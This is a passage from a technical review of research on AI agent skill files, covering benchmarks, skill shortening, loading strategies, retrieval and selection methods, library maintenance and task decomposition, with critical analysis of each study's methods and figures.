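SkillsBench tests work tasks from eight fields, including analysing flood risk from river data and comparing investment funds' filings. Most would take a specialist between one and four hours. The current version has 87 tasks, while Song and Wei used a version with 88, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people had written for that kind of work and reviewers had checked. Over 9,396 runs, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). Natural science tasks gained the most (28.8 points), and mathematics and operations research tasks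 gained the least (9.7 points).

This experiment has no condition in which the agent loads a whole library. Agents with skills used the normal staged loading, and each task's folder held only skills meant for that task. The 16.6-point average gain therefore applies when someone has already picked the right few skills. The experiment does not show how much of that gain would remain if the agent had to choose from a library of 200 skills, or if all 200 skill bodies were in its context.

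The benchmark does contain some evidence for keeping the set small. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Length showed a similar pattern:

| Length of the task's skills | Gain, points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
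| Detailed | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

Li and colleagues call these comparisons "ablations", which normally means removing a part and measuring the effect, but the short and long skills belong to different tasks. The five tasks with comprehensive skills may be ones where even short written advice would help little. A proper test would be to remove two skills from a task that has five and run the task again.

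The poor result with long skills may also be due to limited context. The benchmark's settings describe a sliding context window of 8,000 tokens that drops the oldest turns first. If this applied in every harness, a long skill would have left less room for the agent's own work, and the result might not apply to agents with larger context windows.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops were 7.4 points, on a task about scheduling exams and another about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so a drop of 7.4 points means four fewer passes, and some of the 13 drops are probably due to chance. The gains were much larger. On the task about funds' filings, agents never passed without skills and passed 68.5% of the time with them.

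The individual runs are stronger evidence of the harm. In them, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed a heavy optimisation method where a simple one would have worked, replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, or required software the agent could not debug. In each case the skill gave one "correct" procedure and no guidance on when to avoid it.

Bad instructions can do worse damage. In a separate test, agents wrote their own skills and a fresh agent then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than for agents with no skills. One agent wrote a skill for analysing 3D scans that wrongly said the measurements were in millimetres, and the next agent followed it and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Much of the loss had other causes, such as agents never opening the new skills or spending so long writing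 one that they did not finish the task.

The benchmark also recorded total token use, which rose with curated skills in 11 of the 18 combinations and fell in seven. In the OpenHands harness, token use per run fell from 1.77 million to 1.09 million for Claude Opus 4.7 but rose from 1.82 million to 4.02 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill bodies are too short to account for changes this large by themselves. The skills' effect on how the agent worked probably mattered more, since a good procedure can save many steps and an elaborate one can add them. Comparing loading methods only by the length of the skill text would miss this effect.

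### Loading less of each skill

Even with selective activation, an agent loads the whole body of a long skill. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies selective loading inside the skill. Its program shortens the skill's description, keeps the essential instructions in the body, and moves the rest into files that the agent can read on request.

They began by surveying 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 26.4% had no description, so an agent has little more than the name to judge them by. In a sample of 90 skills, a language model classified only 38.5% of the passages as instructions to act on. Most of the rest was background, examples and templates.

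To shorten a description, the program removes points one at a time and checks whether a model can still pick the skill from six candidates. It then installs the skill in Claude Code and restores some of the deleted points if the skill no longer activates. This cut descriptions by 48% on average. Of 600 skills, 252 activated in Claude Code with the shortened description, 245 needed some text restored, 39 needed their original description, and 64 did not activate even with the original.

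Gao and colleagues report that every skill that worked before still worked afterwards. This result is partly guaranteed, because a skill that went back to its original description also counted as a success. The test was also easy, because each skill had only five competitors. In a library of 200, words that look unnecessary among six skills may be all that distinguishes one skill from a similar one.

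Shortening the bodies removed 39% of their tokens on average. A marketing skill, for example, went from 2,543 tokens to 540, with its templates, examples and background in three separate files. Gao and colleagues then generated five tasks for each of the 600 skills and had the model Qwen3.5 attempt them in three ways:

- With no skill, it scored 0.684 out of 1.
- With the original body and all reference files loaded, it scored 0.722.
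- With the shortened body and other files on request, it scored 0.742.

The last two conditions come close to comparing full and selective loading within a single skill. The difference of 0.020 is small, but the original skills added only 0.038. A quarter of the skills improved when shortened, and 14% got worse. A common problem was that an example also served as a rule. Suppose a skill's sample report puts every date in the same format, but its instructions never mention dates. If the sample moves to another file, the agent may never see the format.

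The improvement is less certain than the saving. When a shortened skill failed one of its tasks, the program could restore passages and try again on the same tasks, which favours the shortened version. Only 38 skills went through this process, so it probably had a limited effect on the average. But in two further tests on 50 skills, the shortened versions scored slightly below the originals, with 0.909 against 0.921 in one and 0.926 against 0.939 in the other. It seems safer to conclude that careful shortening preserves most of a skill's value. Cruder methods preserved less, with a score of 0.694 for deleting random sentences to reach the same length and 0.791 for cutting off the end.

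Gao and colleagues also use SkillsBench as an independent check, but their figures are hard to believe. They report that the agent passed all 87 tasks with the original skills, all 87 with the shortened ones, and 86 with no skills. In Li and colleagues' own SkillsBench results, the best of the 18 combinations passed 51.5% without skills. The two teams cannot have been measuring the same thing. Also, a test that an agent passes almost perfectly without skills cannot show whether shortening the skills does harm.

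### The case for keeping instructions loaded

An agent must open a skill to follow it. In SkillsBench runs with curated skills, agents opened at least one skill in only about 73% of runs, although the folder contained only skills meant for the task. The rate ranged from 46% to 99% across combinations of model and harness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that an agent may fail some tasks because it doesn't open a skill. In OpenHands, it opened a skill in 54% of its runs and passed 68.7% of those. It passed about 34% of the remaining runs, almost exactly its pass rate without skills. In Google's own harness, it opened skills in 90% of its runs, and its overall pass rate was eight points higher than in OpenHands. The harnesses differ in other ways, and the model may have skipped skills on tasks where they would not have helped. Even so, keeping the instructions in the context would have removed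 the risk of failing because a skill wasn't opened.

Deciding whether to open a skill is hardest when the model does not know what it is missing. A programming model trained before a library's new version was released may confidently write code for the old one and have no reason to look anything up. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes this problem at Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js. Vercel's engineers tested coding agents on Next.js 16 features that were too new to be in the models' training data. They compared a skill containing the documentation with AGENTS.md, a file whose text is in the agent's context at every step.

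| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A documentation skill | 53% |
| The skill and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Agents did not open the skill in 56% of cases. Telling them to use it raised use to over 95%, but the wording of the instruction affected how well they worked. Agents told that they must use the skill tended to read the documentation first and overlook the project. In one test, an agent given this instruction wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to the settings file. An agent told to look at the project first and then open the skill wrote the page correctly and also changed the settings file.

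Vercel was testing its own product, probably on a small number of cases. It does not give the number, but all its pass rates are consistent with a set of 19. If that is the size, the difference between 79% and 100% is four cases. The AGENTS.md version also included an instruction to prefer the documentation over what the model had learned in training, so the location of the text was not the only thing that changed.

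The winning version kept an 8-kilobyte index of file names in the context, perhaps 2,000 tokens, rather than the full documentation, and the agent opened the documents it needed. The agent no longer had to decide whether to consult the documentation at all. Vercel still recommends skills for specific jobs that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading a project to a new version.

An edit near the start of a long context is also expensive, because the tokens after it can no longer be read from the cache. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), Ji, whose team built the general-purpose agent Manus, reports that a typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls and that the model reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $3 uncached and $0.30 cached.

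Ji's team tried adding and removing tools during a task and now advises against it in most cases. Tool definitions usually sit near the start of the context, so changing them invalidates the cache. The model can also get confused when its earlier steps refer to a tool that is no longer on the list. Manus therefore keeps the full list in place, and the harness blocks unsuitable tool names when the model is about to name a tool.

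This account concerns tools, and Ji publishes no figures comparing the two designs. For skills, it is an argument against a router that rewrites the list of skills before every step, which would lose much of the benefit of caching. Ordinary activation adds the skill's body at the end of the context and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cache still works.

Finally, a small library may fit in the context without any selection. Five skills of median length come to about 6,000 tokens, or 3% of a 200,000-token context. In the Workday study, all three models found the right code every time with five skills loaded in full. With 20 skills, even the best of them failed in almost a third of runs, so loading every skill suits models of that size only when the library is quite small. Newer and larger models may handle more skills, but the study did not include them.

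Instructions that stay loaded also have to be right, because a mistake in them can affect every task. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, by the website-building company Wix, gives an idea of the harm by comparing skills with documentation that the agent fetched as needed. On tasks that extended Wix's software, agents completed 78% with skills and 85% with documentation. On tasks that used its programming interface, they completed 80% with either.

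One skill had instructions to build a component with a popular library, although the project used Wix's own system. The agent built the component, discovered the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the documentation. Where the skills were accurate, they reduced token use by 30–50%. The comparison somewhat favoured the documentation, because Wix had corrected the documentation after studying agents' failures but had left the skills unchanged. The completion rates are also rough, because agents judged their own success on each task.

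### Where each approach won

How much an agent saves by loading less depends on how much of the text a task needs. *Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) tested this at Microsoft by dividing individual skills into sections. One version put every section in the context. Another put only a short core there and let the model request other sections through a tool. The table shows the change in input tokens from the first version to the second. For the last three benchmarks, which involve many steps, each cached token counts as a tenth of a token.

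| Benchmark | Full skill, tokens | What the skill contains | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, answering questions | 1,966 | Overview and 5 sections | +48.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench, editing spreadsheets | 8,116 | Core and 6 specialised sections | −35.6% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 1,087 | 6 short procedures, needed repeatedly | −12.6% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 6,097 | 16 procedures, one per task | −62.5% |
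| SynthProc, artificial procedures | 9,728 | 45 operations, varying by step | −73.0% |

The increase on SearchQA came largely from an instruction to load a section before answering, which led to 2,453 model calls for 1,400 questions. A hybrid version put a short summary of each section in the context and let the model fetch the full text if the summary was not enough. This version made 1,420 calls and reduced input by 27.4%. The summaries came to about 385 tokens, and the agent answered nearly all questions without fetching the full text.

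Nakasuji also gives a formula for estimating the saving on a single-step task. Let s be the length of an optional section and p the probability that the task needs it. F is the harness's fixed text, c the skill's core, X the text of the task and T the description of the loading tool, all in tokens. With r calls to the model, the expected saving is roughly:

Σ(1 − p)s − [(r − 1)(F + c + X) + rT]

The first part is the text the agent avoids reading, and the second is the overhead of making extra calls. Suppose a skill has ten optional sections of 600 tokens, F + c + X is 3,000, the tool's description takes 200, and loading requires one extra call. The overhead is 3,000 + 2 × 200 = 3,400 tokens. If a task has a one in ten chance of needing each section, the agent avoids 5,400 tokens on average and saves 2,000. If the chance is one in two, it avoids only 3,000 and uses 400 more than if it had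 loaded everything.

Most of these gains are in cost. Nakasuji found no significant difference in performance, but the three multi-step benchmarks had only 40 to 84 tasks each, too few to rule out a moderate loss. In the Workday study, selective activation also helped small models find the right skill once the library reached 50 skills. Selective activation should help most in large libraries of specialised skills, where each task needs only a few and the agent can tell from the request which ones.

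Permanent loading works best for short instructions that most tasks need and for information that an agent would not think to look up. In the earlier example of a company with 200 skills, the rule that all customer figures are confidential belongs in the permanent instructions, because an agent preparing slides might never search for it. The agent can load the 2,000-token procedure for formatting the quarterly accounts only when someone asks for them.

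## Experiments on whether agents pick and use the right skill

An agent with a large skill library can make five kinds of error when choosing skills. Each would look different in the run log of the earlier sales task, which needs the Excel, PowerPoint and report-mailing skills.

| Error | Example in the sales task | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | The agent makes slides from general knowledge and misses the company template | It reads no skill before making the slides |
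| Wrong skill | It picks the PDF skill, whose description mentions reports, and sends a PDF | It reads the PDF skill but never the PowerPoint one |
| Needless skill | It activates a data-cleaning skill for a spreadsheet that is already clean | Extra steps and tokens, often with the same result |
| Incomplete set | It activates Excel and PowerPoint but sends the email without the mailing skill | It calls the mail tool without checking the staff directory |
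| Conflicting skills | It activates the mailing skill, which attaches files, and a data-protection skill that allows only links | It reads both skills, then follows one or switches between them |

A failed tool call usually returns an error message, so the model can notice the failure and try again. The wrong skill loads without an error and gives the agent sensible instructions, so the run can still produce a finished file. Someone has to compare that file with the request to spot the mistake. It can be even harder to spot a mistake when the agent didn't load a skill, because the log has no entry for it and the agent may not have needed it.

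When an error message does appear, it may point to the wrong cause. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user wanted 100 shares at a limit price of $150. Without skills, the agent placed the order correctly. With a skill for placing stock orders, it looked up the live price of $227.16 and used that instead. The order failed because the account held too little money, and the agent then tried to cancel an old order that had already gone through. The error messages concerned the balance and the old order, not the skill. With more money in the account, the agent would have placed the order at the wrong price and seen no error.

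That skill suited the request, and its instructions told the agent to keep a limit price set by the user. The agent found the skill and decided to use it, but did not follow it. Each of these three stages can fail separately, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

### Finding a relevant skill

The simplest way to search a skill library is by word overlap. BM25, a standard formula for this, scores each text by the words it shares with the request, gives rare words more weight and corrects for text length. If the user asks for "slides", BM25 can miss a skill whose text mentions only "presentations".

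An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "slides" can match "presentations". A search system computes an embedding for every skill in advance, then embeds each new request and returns the skills with the closest embeddings.

A second-stage reranker reads the request with each top candidate and scores the pair. It can make finer distinctions than an embedding but is too slow to run on a whole library. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Is Not Document*, calculate that reranking 20 candidates takes at most about 92,000 tokens, while scoring all 10,246 skills in their collection could take 47 million.

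Researchers had already used search to choose tools. Gan and Sun introduced RAG-MCP in 2025 to stop long lists of tools from filling the context. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), it compares the user's query with the documentation of different MCP servers and gives the model all the tools from the server that matches best. This keeps most tools out of the context, but it can miss part of what the task needs, as can a router that scores a mixed request as a whole.

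*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on a pool of 78,361 public skills, then again after adding 780 distractors written by a language model. The 75 queries were SkillsBench tasks, of which 24 need one skill and 51 need several. For example, one query needs a skill that transcribes speech, and a distractor for it synchronises subtitles with video.

The table shows how often a needed skill ranked first, averaged over the two pools.

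| Search method | Full skill text | Name and description only |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model | 56.0% | 18.7% |
| Large embedding model | 64.0% | 25.3% |
| Large embedding model and large reranker | 68.0% | 24.0% |
| SkillRouter (small embedding model and reranker, trained on skills) | 74.0% | 27.3% |

The scores of the three untrained systems fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when the skill body was hidden. BM25 with the full text scored 31.4%, higher than any of the four systems scored without the body. The median description in the pool has 21 words and the median body has 704, so many descriptions probably leave out the details that distinguish a skill from similar skills.

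To test whether better descriptions would help, Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the correct skills' descriptions from the skills' bodies, without seeing the queries. Scores rose to between 53% and 61%, still 7 to 21 points below those with the full text. The gain might be smaller in practice, because only the correct skills got new descriptions, which may have made them stand out.

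These results concern small models that rank skills once. An agent that runs its own searches may depend less on the skill's body. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a library of 34,198 public skills, letting it search repeatedly and rephrase its queries. Using names and descriptions alone, it found 63.5% of the needed skills within its top five. Adding the bodies raised this to 65.5%. A single embedding search with the task description found 47.0%, and repeated searches by word overlap found 26.6%. The two studies use different measures and libraries, but both draw their tasks from SkillsBench. The difference between their results is therefore probably partly due to the capable model doing the search.

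Training on skills also mattered more than model size. SkillRouter, with 1.2 billion parameters, beat the untrained pair of large models, with 16 billion, by six points. That lead amounts to only six queries on the original pool and three on the harder one. In *SkillRet* (2026), a test with 4,392 queries, training raised the best score from 70.3 to 86.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards ranking the right skills near the top.

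The gains from training do not always carry over to a different collection of skills. SkillRouter's embedding model put a needed skill first for 65.3% of queries in its own test but only 22.1% in Wang and colleagues' test, where a model of the same size without this training reached 43.1%. Nearly half of the requests that Wang and colleagues generated were in English for skills written in Chinese, or the reverse. SkillRouter's training may not have covered such mismatches.

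Zheng and colleagues also gave the search results to four coding agents. The agents passed 14.9% of tasks without skills and 32.7% with exactly the right ones. They passed 27.6% with only SkillRouter's top candidate and 27.8% with its top ten.

Those last two figures are almost the same because a gain on multi-skill tasks offset a loss on single-skill tasks. Going from one candidate to ten lowered the pass rate on single-skill tasks from 29.9% to 26.0% and raised it on multi-skill tasks from 26.5% to 28.6%. With the untrained large models, the pass rate also fell on single-skill tasks, from 26.7% to 20.5%, and rose on multi-skill tasks, from 25.3% to 27.8%. A longer list seems to help when the task needs several skills and to distract the agent when the task needs only one.

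SkillRouter's advantage over the large models was only about two points in these runs. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and with 900 runs per condition it could easily be due to chance.

### Finding a complete set

When a task needs only one skill, ranking that skill first is enough. On queries that needed several skills, SkillRouter placed all of them in the top ten only 35.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the untrained large models. Searching separately for each subtask might do better.

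To build their test, Wang and colleagues sampled groups of two or three skills on similar topics and asked a language model whether any natural request would need all of them. The model either wrote such a request or rejected the group and gave a reason. For example, two code-review skills are redundant. The model accepted 56.3% of the pairs and 36.5% of the groups of three, so skills on similar topics are often not needed together.

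The main measure is Set-Compat. If a query needs m skills, the system scores 1 when those skills take the first m places in its ranking and 0 otherwise. In the sales task, a ranking with the PDF skill third and the mailing skill fourth would score 0. The best system put a needed skill first for 75.4% of all queries but ranked the complete set first for only 33.3% of multi-skill queries.

Wang and colleagues trained their models on the rejections as well as the accepted requests. This lowered the embedding model's Set-Compat score from 28.1% to 21.6%. An embedding model gives each skill one fixed position, whatever the request. If training moves a second code-review skill away from a request where it is redundant, the skill also moves away from other requests that need it.

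The reranker doesn't have this problem because it reads the request and the skill together. Adding rejections to its training data raised its score from 29.5% to 33.3%. When Wang and colleagues attached the rejections to the wrong requests, it scored 29.7%. The reranker must therefore have learned something about which skills suit which requests, not just benefited from seeing more difficult examples.

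Even so, the reranker scores skills one at a time and never compares them directly. It may learn that requests for code review usually need one skill, but it cannot detect that the mailing skill calls for attachments while the data-protection skill forbids them. Set-Compat would not reveal this conflict either. The requests were synthetic, and because no agent attempted them, the study measures only the first stage, finding skills.

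### Deciding whether to use it

A relevant skill can still be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs in which an agent attempted the same task once with skills available and once without. Skills turned a failure into a success in 13.5% of pairs and a success into a failure in 8.4%. They had no clear effect in the other 78.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, skills did harm in 16 pairs and helped in five. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two runs of the same task can end differently even with the same setup.

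The harmful skills looked as relevant as the helpful ones. The average similarity between the task and skill embeddings was 0.721 when skills helped and 0.719 when they did harm, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Better search would therefore do little to prevent these errors.

Chen and colleagues' method, SelSkill, trains the agent's own model to decide when to activate a skill. It works as follows:

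1. The agent attempts training tasks with skills available. At each point, the program measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, using the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token.
2. The program picks up to three highly uncertain points that follow a skill call and three from the rest of the run.
3. At each point it makes two branches with exactly the same history. In one the agent must activate a skill, and in the other it must skip it. Both branches then continue to the end of the task.
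4. A branch that succeeds beats one that fails. If both succeed, the one with fewer steps wins. If both fail, the program discards the pair.
5. The program also collects ten complete attempts at each task and pairs successful runs with failed ones.
6. The model trains on both sets of pairs, and the process repeats with the new model.

Training uses direct preference optimisation. Let Δ(y) be the increase in the log-probability of a text y compared with the model before training. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, training minimises the loss −log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. For the branches, the loss counts only the agent's first three turns after the split, to focus training on the decision.

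Chen and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld's household tasks and on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions over several turns.

| | No skills | Skills, no extra training | Skills with SelSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success | 78.9% | 75.8% | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld, skill calls per run | 0 | 2.55 | 0.44 |
| ALFWorld, precision | – | 70.9% | 100% |
| BFCL, success | 14.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% |
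| BFCL, skill calls per run | 0 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| BFCL, precision | – | 44.0% | 73.5% |

SelSkill raised success by 10.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on BFCL over an agent with the same skills but no extra training. On ALFWorld, that untrained agent did worse than one without skills, so SelSkill's gain over the agent without skills was smaller, at 7.8 points. The ALFWorld percentages all fit a test set of 128 tasks, which would make 7.8 points a difference of ten tasks. The agent without skills also had no preference training, which could explain some of the gain. However, training on complete runs alone gave only 75.0%, which suggests that extra training by itself was not enough.

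Precision here means the share of attempted skill calls that were valid and ran to completion. It does not measure whether the agent needed the skill. In one run, the agent had to put a tomato on a microwave and activated a skill for heating objects. The first call worked, so it raised precision even though the task didn't require heating. The agent then put the tomato down, called the skill twice more with nothing in its hands, and finished in 18 steps instead of about six. The fall in calls per run on ALFWorld is better evidence that the agent learned to skip unnecessary skills.

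Three simpler changes did worse on ALFWorld than the ordinary setup with skills. Telling the agent to avoid unnecessary skills gave 71.9%, as did putting the full text of every skill in the context. Adding an explicit option to skip gave 70.3%.

The trained agent never called any of the 50 irrelevant skills added to the BFCL library, but its success rate still fell from 24.2% to 21.4% after they were added. These skills covered unrelated subjects such as fitness tracking and music, so ignoring them was a much easier test than choosing from a library full of similar skills.

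A router can also learn from past runs, without any change to the agent. *CompSkill* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of different skills on the same task. If the chance of success with skill i is σ(aᵢ − d), where aᵢ is how useful the skill is and d is the difficulty of the task, then the odds of success are e^(aᵢ − d). The odds for skill i divided by those for skill j are e^(aᵢ − aⱼ), so the unknown difficulty cancels out. Only tasks where one skill succeeds and the other fails provide information about which is better.

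With one skill chosen this way, two recent models completed 256 and 260 of 332 question-answering tasks, more than with any other method tested. On two other benchmarks, one of them ALFWorld, the method only matched the strongest alternatives. It also needs a record of earlier runs, which doesn't exist for a newly installed skill.

### What remains under realistic conditions

Liu and colleagues made SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic, so their experiment covers all three stages. They started with the benchmark's own curated skills, which for a task about flood days include the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. They then added distractors, later made the agent search the 34,198 public skills, and finally removed the benchmark's skills from the search.

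| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Right skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Right skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Right skills plus distractors | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches, right skills in the collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches, right skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Each percentage comes from 252 runs, so a step of three or four points may be chance, but Claude's total drop of 17 points is very unlikely to be. Claude's largest single drop came when distractors were added, even though it then had only about five skills to choose from. Liu and colleagues had searched for distractors that matched the task, which probably made them hard to tell apart from the right skills. Claude activated the complete set in 49% of runs without distractors and 31% with them.

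A third model, Kimi K2.5, seems to have had more trouble following skills than deciding to use them. It activated skills in 86% of runs when left to decide, and telling it to load all of them made almost no difference (38.5% against 38.9%). After the right skills were removed, it passed 19.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 21.8% it passed with no skills at all. The large gains in the original SkillsBench experiment therefore depend heavily on someone having written suitable skills for the task.

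Liu and colleagues also let agents rewrite the skills they had found. The agent first attempted the task, judged which skills had helped, and combined the useful parts into new ones. When the collection included the right skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the collection did not include them, Claude's rate barely changed (38.4% before, 37.9% after). Part of Claude's gain could come from the practice attempt, since the agent without skills did not get one.

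*SkillRAE* (Meng, Wang and Fang, 2026) rearranges the skill text before the agent starts work. The program selects whole skills, then adds short passages from skills it did not select. In the sales task, it might leave out the data-protection skill but keep its rule about sending links. On SkillsBench, the method scored 29.3%. The paper reports this as an 11.7% improvement over the benchmark's own skills, which is a relative figure equal to about three percentage points.

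Better selection also leaves many failures unfixed. Chen and colleagues examined BFCL failures after training with SelSkill. Of the failures they could attribute to a cause, only 7.2% came from choosing the wrong skill or function, while 40.3% came from missing knowledge about the software and 52.5% from reasoning errors later in the task.

### Defects that build up in a library

These experiments use a fixed set of skills, but a company's skill library changes over time. Someone may write a second skill for sending email without noticing the first, or the staff directory may move, leaving a dead link in the existing skill. An agent that works around the dead link without fixing the skill finishes the current email, but the same problem recurs on the next run.

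*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls such defects technical debt, a software engineering term for shortcuts and neglected repairs that cause trouble later. Its program checks how often each skill has been useful, whether it has duplicates, whether its outputs fit the skills that use them, how often it fails, and whether it checks its result. The program can then merge duplicates, repair or remove a skill, add a missing check, or insert a step that converts one skill's output into the format another needs. It also passes risk along chains of dependent skills, so a sound skill that depends on an unreliable one gets a higher risk score.

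Song and colleagues tested the cleaned library with seven existing agents on ALFWorld. With 200 skills, success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. An agent that combines word overlap with embeddings gained the most, rising from 38.2% to 41.1%. An agent whose language model ranks the skills improved by only 0.5 points, perhaps because the model already avoided the defective ones.

The full SkillOps agent, which also plans the task, scored 79.5%, and turning off the maintenance lowered this to 71.9%. A run counts as successful only if its planned sequence of actions exactly matches a reference sequence, so the score measures planning. An agent could plan correctly and still fail to carry out the steps.

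In a separate test with a library of 2,000 skills, SkillOps had a much larger advantage, scoring 80.5% against 49.4% for the next-best agent. Most of that gap probably has little to do with maintenance, because the other agents had to work out for themselves which objects each action applied to, while SkillOps could use the correct answers in some settings. With a library of 200 skills, the next-best agent scored 70.6% when given those answers and 51.0% without them.

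The larger libraries were also artificial, since only 229 of the skills were real and Song and colleagues added deliberately damaged copies to reach 2,000. The real skills came from SkillsBench, which covers professional work, but the test tasks were household chores. The results support removing duplicates and repairing broken skills before a search, but they don't show how quickly such defects build up in a library in everyday use.

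## Experiments on splitting a task by context

Search systems find one relevant skill far more often than they find every skill a task needs. One remedy is to split the task first and look for skills separately for each part. Someone, or some program, then has to settle what must be true before each subtask starts, what it must produce and what it hands over. The earlier sales task might split like this:

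| Subtask | Can start when | Finished when | Hands over | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the spreadsheet | The agent can open the spreadsheet | Regional totals match the source rows | Totals, a chart and a note of any gaps | Excel |
| Make the slides | The totals and chart exist | A slide file in the company template exists | The file's location and the note of gaps | PowerPoint |
| Email the manager | The slides exist and one person matches the name | The mail tool confirms the message | A confirmation for the user | Report-mailing |

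The handover affects which skills the next subtask needs. If the analysis passes on a table of totals, the slide subtask needs only the PowerPoint skill. If it passes on the raw spreadsheet, the slide subtask also needs the Excel skill, and splitting the task has little benefit. If the note about missing data is lost in a handover, the email may present incomplete figures as final, and the mailing skill would not prevent this.

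### Routines with a start and an end

The idea of a routine with its own start and end conditions comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed the options framework, which defines such a routine, called an option, as ω = (I, π, β). I is the initiation set (where the routine may start), π is the policy (what it does) and β is the termination condition (when it stops). These match C, π and T in Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill.

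A robot's option for leaving a room could start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door and stop at the doorway. A higher-level controller then chooses between options instead of individual movements.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) applies this to skills that run as subagents. The skill's body again serves as π, but its description now states what input the subagent expects (corresponding to I) and what output it returns (corresponding to β). The paper calls these statements input and output contracts.

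The comparison is inexact because an option has access to the same state of the world as the controller, whereas a subagent starts with only the text it receives. Also, a program evaluates β as the option runs, while an output contract is a sentence that the model may fail to satisfy, and nothing enforces it unless a developer adds a check.

Some systems already organise whole skill libraries this way. *Omni-IO Skills* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 27 skills an applicability condition, inputs, a procedure, outputs and links to other skills. The harness arranges subtasks in a dependency graph and runs independent ones in parallel. If a subtask fails, the harness cancels only the subtasks that need its output. Test scores rose sharply, but the system also gave agents new tools for audio, video and 3D files, so the gain is weak evidence that splitting helps.

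### Ranking skills for each subtask

In July 2026, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Task Decomposition-Guided Reranking for Adaptive Agent Skill Retrieval*, introduced SkillReranker, which uses start and end conditions to choose skills. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model selects 30 candidates from 67,884 public skills by comparing their names and descriptions with the request.
2. A language model lists the subtasks and the states between them. "Put a clean fork in countertop" becomes three subtasks (get, clean and place the fork) and four states, from "not obtained" to "clean and on the countertop".
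3. The program looks up each candidate's start and end states, which a language model extracted in advance. A skill for cooling objects, for example, starts with the agent holding the object at a fridge or freezer and ends with the object cold.
4. A reranker matches these to the task's states, so each skill becomes an arrow from one state to a later one.
5. The program cuts the task into stages at states where many arrows meet and few pass over.
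6. It picks the best skill for each stage and removes duplicates.

For step 5, each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1 for the skill's relevance to the whole request. If the task has n states, the program calculates three sums for each intermediate state i:

- In(i) adds the weights of skills that end at or before i, each divided by 1 + distance/(n − 1).
- Out(i) does the same for skills that start at or after i.
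- Cross(i) adds the full weights of skills that pass over i.

The program cuts at i if In(i) and Out(i) are both larger than Cross(i).

Suppose the Excel, PowerPoint and mailing skills have weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a combined skill that goes straight from a spreadsheet to finished slides has a weight of 0.5. At the state "figures ready", In is 0.8, Out is 0.7 + 0.6/(1 + 1/3) = 1.15, and Cross is 0.5, so the program splits the task there. If the combined skill had a weight of 0.9, Cross would exceed In, and one skill would cover both the analysis and the slides. The split therefore depends on the skill library as well as the task.

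This calculation follows the paper's prose explanation. In the printed formula, Cross also counts skills that start at i, so the last intermediate state could never qualify and the sales task would get at most two skills.

Within a stage, the program adds the logarithms of a skill's fit scores for the whole request and for that stage. This ranks skills by the product of the two scores, which favours skills that do reasonably well on both. A skill that scores 0.5 on each (a product of 0.25) ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 (0.18).

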